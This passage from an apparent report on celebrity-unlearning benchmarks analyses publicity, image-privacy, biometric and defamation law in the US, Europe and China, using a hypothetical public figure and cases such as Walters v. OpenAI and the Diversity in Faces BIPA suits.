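| University laboratory in Beijing | Use disclosed facts within a reasonable scope | Stop if the person clearly refuses; get consent if the effect on the person is major; assess the impact of using health facts | What scope is reasonable; whether disclosed health facts still need separate consent; how the limit on releasing data applies to public facts |

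## Likeness, biometric and defamation law

Mara Velling has little recourse under data protection law against the AI company in Los Angeles, because a magazine had already reported her illness. She could still try older claims that protect her name, face and reputation, but most would fail against researchers who give away a text benchmark. Researchers face more legal risk if they sell a product, publish private photographs, measure faces or release a model that makes damaging false statements about real people.

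### Commercial use of a name

In many US states, the right of publicity lets people control commercial uses of their identity. California's statute dates from 1971. Under the text in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3344*, Velling would have to show that the company knowingly used her name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness without her consent. She would also have to show that the company used it on or in products, or to advertise or sell something, and that this injured her.

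A public figure could easily prove that a company knowingly used her name without consent, since her name is on its list of targets. It would be harder to prove that the use was commercial. A free file of test questions is unlikely to count as merchandise, and a company that runs the questions on its own models is not using her name to sell anything. Her case would be stronger if the company sold the benchmark, or advertised an unlearning service with her photograph and a promise that it could make any chatbot forget her. A university that publishes its results and gives the data away is a very unlikely defendant.

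Velling has little financial reason to sue. A successful claimant gets $750 or her actual losses, whichever is greater, plus any profits from the use, and a court may add punitive damages. But the loser pays the winner's legal fees, so a weak claim could cost Velling far more than $750.

Section 3344 exempts news, public affairs and sports accounts, as well as political campaigns, but not research. That omission matters more for claims based on case law. Right of Publicity Roadmap's *California* notes that the state's judges have developed their own versions of the right alongside the statute. In 1983, in a case brought by Clint Eastwood, a California appeals court said that such a claim covers the use of someone's identity to the defendant's advantage, "commercially or otherwise". A celebrity could argue that a research team gained citations and grants by using her name.

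The team would rely on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In 2007 a federal appeals court let a company use baseball players' names and statistics in paid fantasy games without a licence, because the information was already available to everyone. Researchers who ask a model which clubs a footballer played for, and charge nothing, have an even stronger case.

Using a person's picture gets less legal protection than using facts about them. In 2001 the California Supreme Court ruled against an artist who sold T-shirts with his drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy act, because he had added too little of his own to their likenesses. Researchers who copy a press photograph into a dataset add nothing to the likeness, so they would have to argue that they aren't selling it.

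### After death

California also protects people for 70 years after they die, under a separate section that AGORA's *California AB 1836* (2024) reproduces. It covers people whose identity had commercial value when they died or because they died. The rights pass to heirs like other property, but heirs can recover damages only for uses that occur after they register a claim with the state. Abraham Lincoln and Charles Dickens died too long ago for anyone to sue, which is another advantage of using them as controls.

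Jimi Hendrix died in 1970, so the 70 years would run until 2040. But his heirs would probably have no claim under this section, because federal courts have generally applied the law of the place where a person was legally resident at death. For Hendrix that was New York, which recognised no such right at the time.

In 2024 California gave heirs a further claim over digital replicas, which are highly realistic computer-generated versions of someone's voice or appearance. Anyone who puts a dead celebrity's replica into a film or recording without permission owes the heirs at least $10,000. The exceptions include "comment, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody". An academic study of whether an image generator could still draw Hendrix after unlearning would have a good argument that it was scholarship.

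Living people get a slightly different rule. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1111* (2026), the bill was meant to update the 1971 law for generative AI. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and under the usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1111* (2026), adds digital replicas to the meaning of "voice or likeness" in section 3344. It uses the definition of a replica from the section on the dead but omits that section's exception for scholarship.

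That omission is less serious for researchers than it looks, because section 3344 still requires a connection with products or advertising. If a Californian team repeated the experiment by Moon and colleagues on erasing celebrities from an image generator, many of the test pictures would be digital replicas, but pictures that stay in a laboratory have no such connection.

### New laws on digital replicas

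Congress is considering the NO FAKES Act, which would create a federal right that goes further. The Act would give every individual control over digital replicas of their voice and appearance, and would make people and companies liable for producing or distributing unauthorised ones (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026). It would also require websites to remove unlicensed deepfakes (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026).

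A bipartisan group of members reintroduced the bill on 20 May 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 18 June. Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

The May version would have changed little for universities. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* describes a new exclusion for nonprofit libraries and archives, and for accredited nonprofit educational institutions that act "without any purpose of direct or indirect commercial advantage". A university team that made fake pictures of actors to test unlearning would probably qualify, but a company laboratory would not. A joint project would be harder to classify, because the company might hope to use the method in a product, which could count as an indirect advantage. The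 U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) records that the committee replaced the whole text of the bill before sending it to the full Senate, so the May wording may not survive.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, added voices to the state's protection of names, photographs and likenesses. It applies to anyone who knowingly makes another person's voice or likeness available to the public without permission, even if they sell nothing. The act exempts scholarship to the extent that the First Amendment protects it, and this exemption should cover sample pictures in a paper.

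Tennessee's ELVIS Act also makes people liable for distributing software whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission. An image generator that has unlearned an actor is meant not to produce her likeness. But the Act might cover the version from before unlearning if a team trained it to draw her especially well, so that others could practise removing her, and then released it.

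Denmark has proposed to protect people's voices and appearance through copyright law. According to a European Parliament briefing (EPRS, 2026), anyone making an imitation of a person available would need consent, and protection would last for 50 years after death. Schjødt's *Owning the Self* describes the proposal as covering anyone whose likeness circulates in Denmark, including foreigners. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission's intellectual property advice service still described the law as a draft with a planned start on 1 July (IP Helpdesk, 2026).

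The exceptions to the draft that IP Helpdesk lists include satire, parody and social criticism, but not research. A Danish team could still make fake pictures of an actor for its own tests, because the draft concerns making imitations available to others. If the team published the pictures, it might need the actor's permission or have to blur her face.

Text benchmarks contain no imitation of anyone's voice or face, so the federal bill and the Danish draft would not affect them. If replica laws spread, they will mainly affect teams that test image, video and voice generators.

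### Photographs of private life

A multimodal benchmark needs pictures of real faces. The photographer or agency usually owns the copyright to each picture, so Chew and colleagues plan to release links instead of images. The person pictured may have a separate claim, even if the copyright owner has given permission.

The leading European case is *Von Hannover v Germany* (2004). German magazines had published photographs of Princess Caroline of Monaco shopping, riding and eating in a restaurant. The German courts allowed most of them, reasoning that someone so prominent had to accept being photographed in public places. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed. It asked whether the photographs contributed to a debate of general interest, and found that they did not, because she held no official role and the articles concerned only her private life.

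In a second case in 2012, the same court accepted the publication of a photograph of Caroline on a skiing holiday. The picture accompanied an article about the illness of her father, Prince Rainier, and how his family behaved during it. The judges treated the reigning prince's health as a matter of general interest. They also considered how well known she was, how she had behaved towards the press before, how the photographer had obtained the picture, and what effect publication had.

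Suppose the private institute in Berlin adds four pictures of Velling to its benchmark. A picture from a premiere is unlikely to cause trouble, because she posed for it as part of her work. A picture of her on a beach with her child is much harder to defend. A magazine might run an article connecting the beach picture to a public question, but a benchmark has no article. The institute could argue that privacy research is itself in the general interest, and a court might agree, but it would then ask why the research needed that picture when any clear photograph of her face would do.

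A European institute that publishes such pictures could therefore be sued, even if it is a university and charges nothing. It can easily avoid most of the risk by discarding pictures that show family, homes or holidays.

Chinese law is more permissive towards researchers. The Civil Code normally requires consent to make, use or publish a recognisable image of someone. Article 1020 makes an exception for scientific research, personal study, art appreciation and classroom teaching if the images are already public and are used only to the extent necessary.

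The laboratory in Beijing could rely on Article 1020 to test whether a model still recognised a singer in published photographs. The article less clearly allows the laboratory to post those photographs for anyone to download. Other scientists need the same pictures to repeat the test, which is a fair argument that sharing is necessary, but the laboratory could meet much of that need by sharing them on request. MMLAB in Hong Kong does something similar with the file that links CelebA's images to identities.

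The research exception also fits fake pictures poorly. Article 1020 refers to using pictures that are already public, and the Civil Code separately prohibits infringing someone's rights in their image through digital forgery. A team that makes pictures of a singer doing things she never did would have to argue that the exception covers them.

### Measuring faces

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 is the American law most likely to worry a company that works with faces. It requires private organisations to get a person's written consent before collecting a scan of their face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 if a violation is negligent and $5,000 if it is intentional or reckless, without proving any financial loss. The Act does not cover photographs themselves, but courts have let people sue over measurements that software extracts from them. Famous people have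 the same rights under BIPA as everyone else, and the Act has no general exemption for research.

The closest precedents are the lawsuits over Diversity in Faces, a dataset that IBM released in 2019. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* describes it as a set of Flickr photographs with measurements of facial features, which IBM offered to researchers to help them reduce bias. Illinois residents whose pictures were in the dataset sued IBM and several companies that had obtained it. The plaintiffs had never used the companies' products or given them any data, and the same would be true of most celebrities in a benchmark.

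A federal judge let six of the eight claims against IBM, which had made the dataset, go ahead at the first stage, according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*. The parties later agreed to end the case, so no court decided whether IBM had broken the law. The suit against the face recognition company FaceFirst also ended by agreement.

Microsoft and Amazon won their BIPA cases in October 2022. Both had downloaded the dataset to see whether it would improve their products and then decided against using it, according to Willkie's *Federal judge in Washington dismisses two BIPA-related class action cases* (2022). BIPA applies only to conduct that takes place mainly in Illinois, and the judge found that theirs did not. Storing an encrypted copy on a server there would not have been enough for the law to apply. He also rejected the claim that the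 companies had unfairly profited, because they had not used the facial measurements or trained their systems on the data.

A court dismissed the suit against Google in March 2024, but the plaintiffs amended it and Google settled on undisclosed terms, according to Biometric Update's *Google settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias*. The location of the conduct was a strong defence in these cases, but it took years of litigation to establish, and Google paid to end its case despite having raised it.

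These outcomes suggest that the risk falls mostly on whoever builds a dataset and measures the faces in it. IBM's good purpose did not stop the case, and the aim of protecting privacy through unlearning would not either. Sharing links instead of photographs might not help much. According to Willkie, the IBM dataset included links to photographs of Illinois residents, and the claims concerned the accompanying measurements.

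A benchmark of text questions involves no biometric data. A multimodal benchmark with photographs may not either, because it is unsettled whether a general-purpose model scans face geometry when it turns a picture into numbers. The legal risk is clearest for projects that run recognition software on the pictures, as Moon and colleagues did to detect celebrities, or that train a face-search system to stop finding someone. A company that released face measurements with a photograph collection on the scale of MS-Celeb-1M would be an obvious target for legal action.

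Universities are mostly safe from BIPA under exemptions unrelated to research. The Act exempts financial institutions subject to federal financial privacy law, and several federal judges in Illinois have applied this exemption to private universities because they administer student loans. State universities are exempt as public bodies.

### False statements by a model

The best-known American ruling on defamation by a chatbot concerns Mark Walters, a radio host who campaigns for gun rights. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. ChatGPT produced a summary in which the complaint accused Walters of fraud and embezzlement, though the case had nothing to do with him. Walters sued OpenAI, in what Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes as apparently the first suit over defamatory statements by a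 chatbot. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025.

One reason was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT carried warnings that it sometimes gave inaccurate information, and Riehl admitted that he had not believed the answer, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). The judge also found that Walters was a public figure who could not prove "actual malice", as Mealey's *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (2025) reports. Actual malice means that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and it does not require spite. Private people usually have to prove only negligence.

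Later disputes have tested how much it matters that the victim warned the company. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely linked him to the 2021 riot at the US Capitol. He alleged that the false statements continued for months after he told the company about them. They settled that August, so the case produced no ruling. In October, he sued Google over other false statements.

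If a team used gradient ascent to make a model forget Velling and then released it, the model might start to give false answers about her that nobody chose or predicted. She would find it very hard to prove actual malice, because knowing that a model makes mistakes is different from knowing that a particular statement is false. Her case would be stronger if she told the team about a specific false accusation and the team left the model online uncorrected.

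Counterfactual tuning puts researchers in a weaker position, since they write the false biography themselves and can't deny knowing that it is false. Their best defence would be a label saying that the model was trained to give invented answers about Velling, because a reader who knows this has no reason to believe those answers. That defence may not hold if another developer builds a chatbot on the model and drops the label. Courts have not settled how far the original researchers would be responsible for what the chatbot's users read.

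The content of a statement matters at least as much as the speaker's fault. A statement is defamatory only if it damages someone's reputation, and falsely saying that Stephen King was born in Beijing does not damage his. The transfer rumours in *OFFSIDE* are mostly harmless too. An invented conviction or affair would be harmful, but researchers have no need to invent one.

Even a flattering invention can lead to a claim under privacy law, though not defamation law. Warren Spahn, a famous baseball pitcher, sued the publisher of a children's biography with made-up conversations and a military decoration he had never received. In 1967 New York's highest court ruled in his favour under the state's privacy statute because the author had knowingly presented fiction as fact. A consistent false biography of King, like those that Ye and colleagues had a language model write, is more like that book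 than an accidental error, but Spahn's publisher sold the book as a true story.

Relatives have stronger defamation claims than the public figures themselves. Jonas Velling has never been famous, so he would usually have to show only that the team was careless when its model generated the claim that he stole from the bakery. The same is probably true of many of the less prominent people in a large dataset such as RETURN. American law does not let anyone sue for defaming the dead, so a team could not be sued for defaming Hendrix. Outside the United States, the law often favours the person named. English and Australian law do not require public figures to prove actual malice, and they generally require the defendant to prove that a damaging statement is true.

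Researchers are very unlikely to lose a defamation case for printing a model's false answers to show that they are false. A claim is more realistic if they release a model that falsely accuses people of crimes, and they can lower that risk by searching its answers for accusations before release.

### What the law leaves out

None of these claims would help Velling with the question about her bowel cancer. The information in it is true, so it cannot defame her. Nobody is using it to sell anything, imitate her or measure her face. An American claim for publishing private facts would also fail, because she had already told a magazine about the cancer. Her complaint is that strangers have used her interview in a way she never intended, and neither the right of publicity nor defamation law was designed to deal with that.

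Courts have good reason to leave this gap in the law, because a rule broad enough to cover Velling's complaint could also let Karsten suppress questions about the road contract. Researchers benefit from freedoms that exist largely to protect reporting and debate about public life.

Using a person's likeness may also create a legal problem when that person does not object. An actor might be happy for a benchmark to include her publicity photograph, while the agency that owns the photograph demands payment. A team that asks its lawyer only about the chance of a lawsuit may therefore spend more effort on the photograph than on a benchmark question about her illness.

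A lack of lawsuits is poor evidence that celebrities don't mind, because suing is expensive, draws attention to the fact at issue, and may bring an award of only $750. If Velling wrote to the company in Los Angeles instead of suing, it could truthfully tell her that she had no case and still remove the question.
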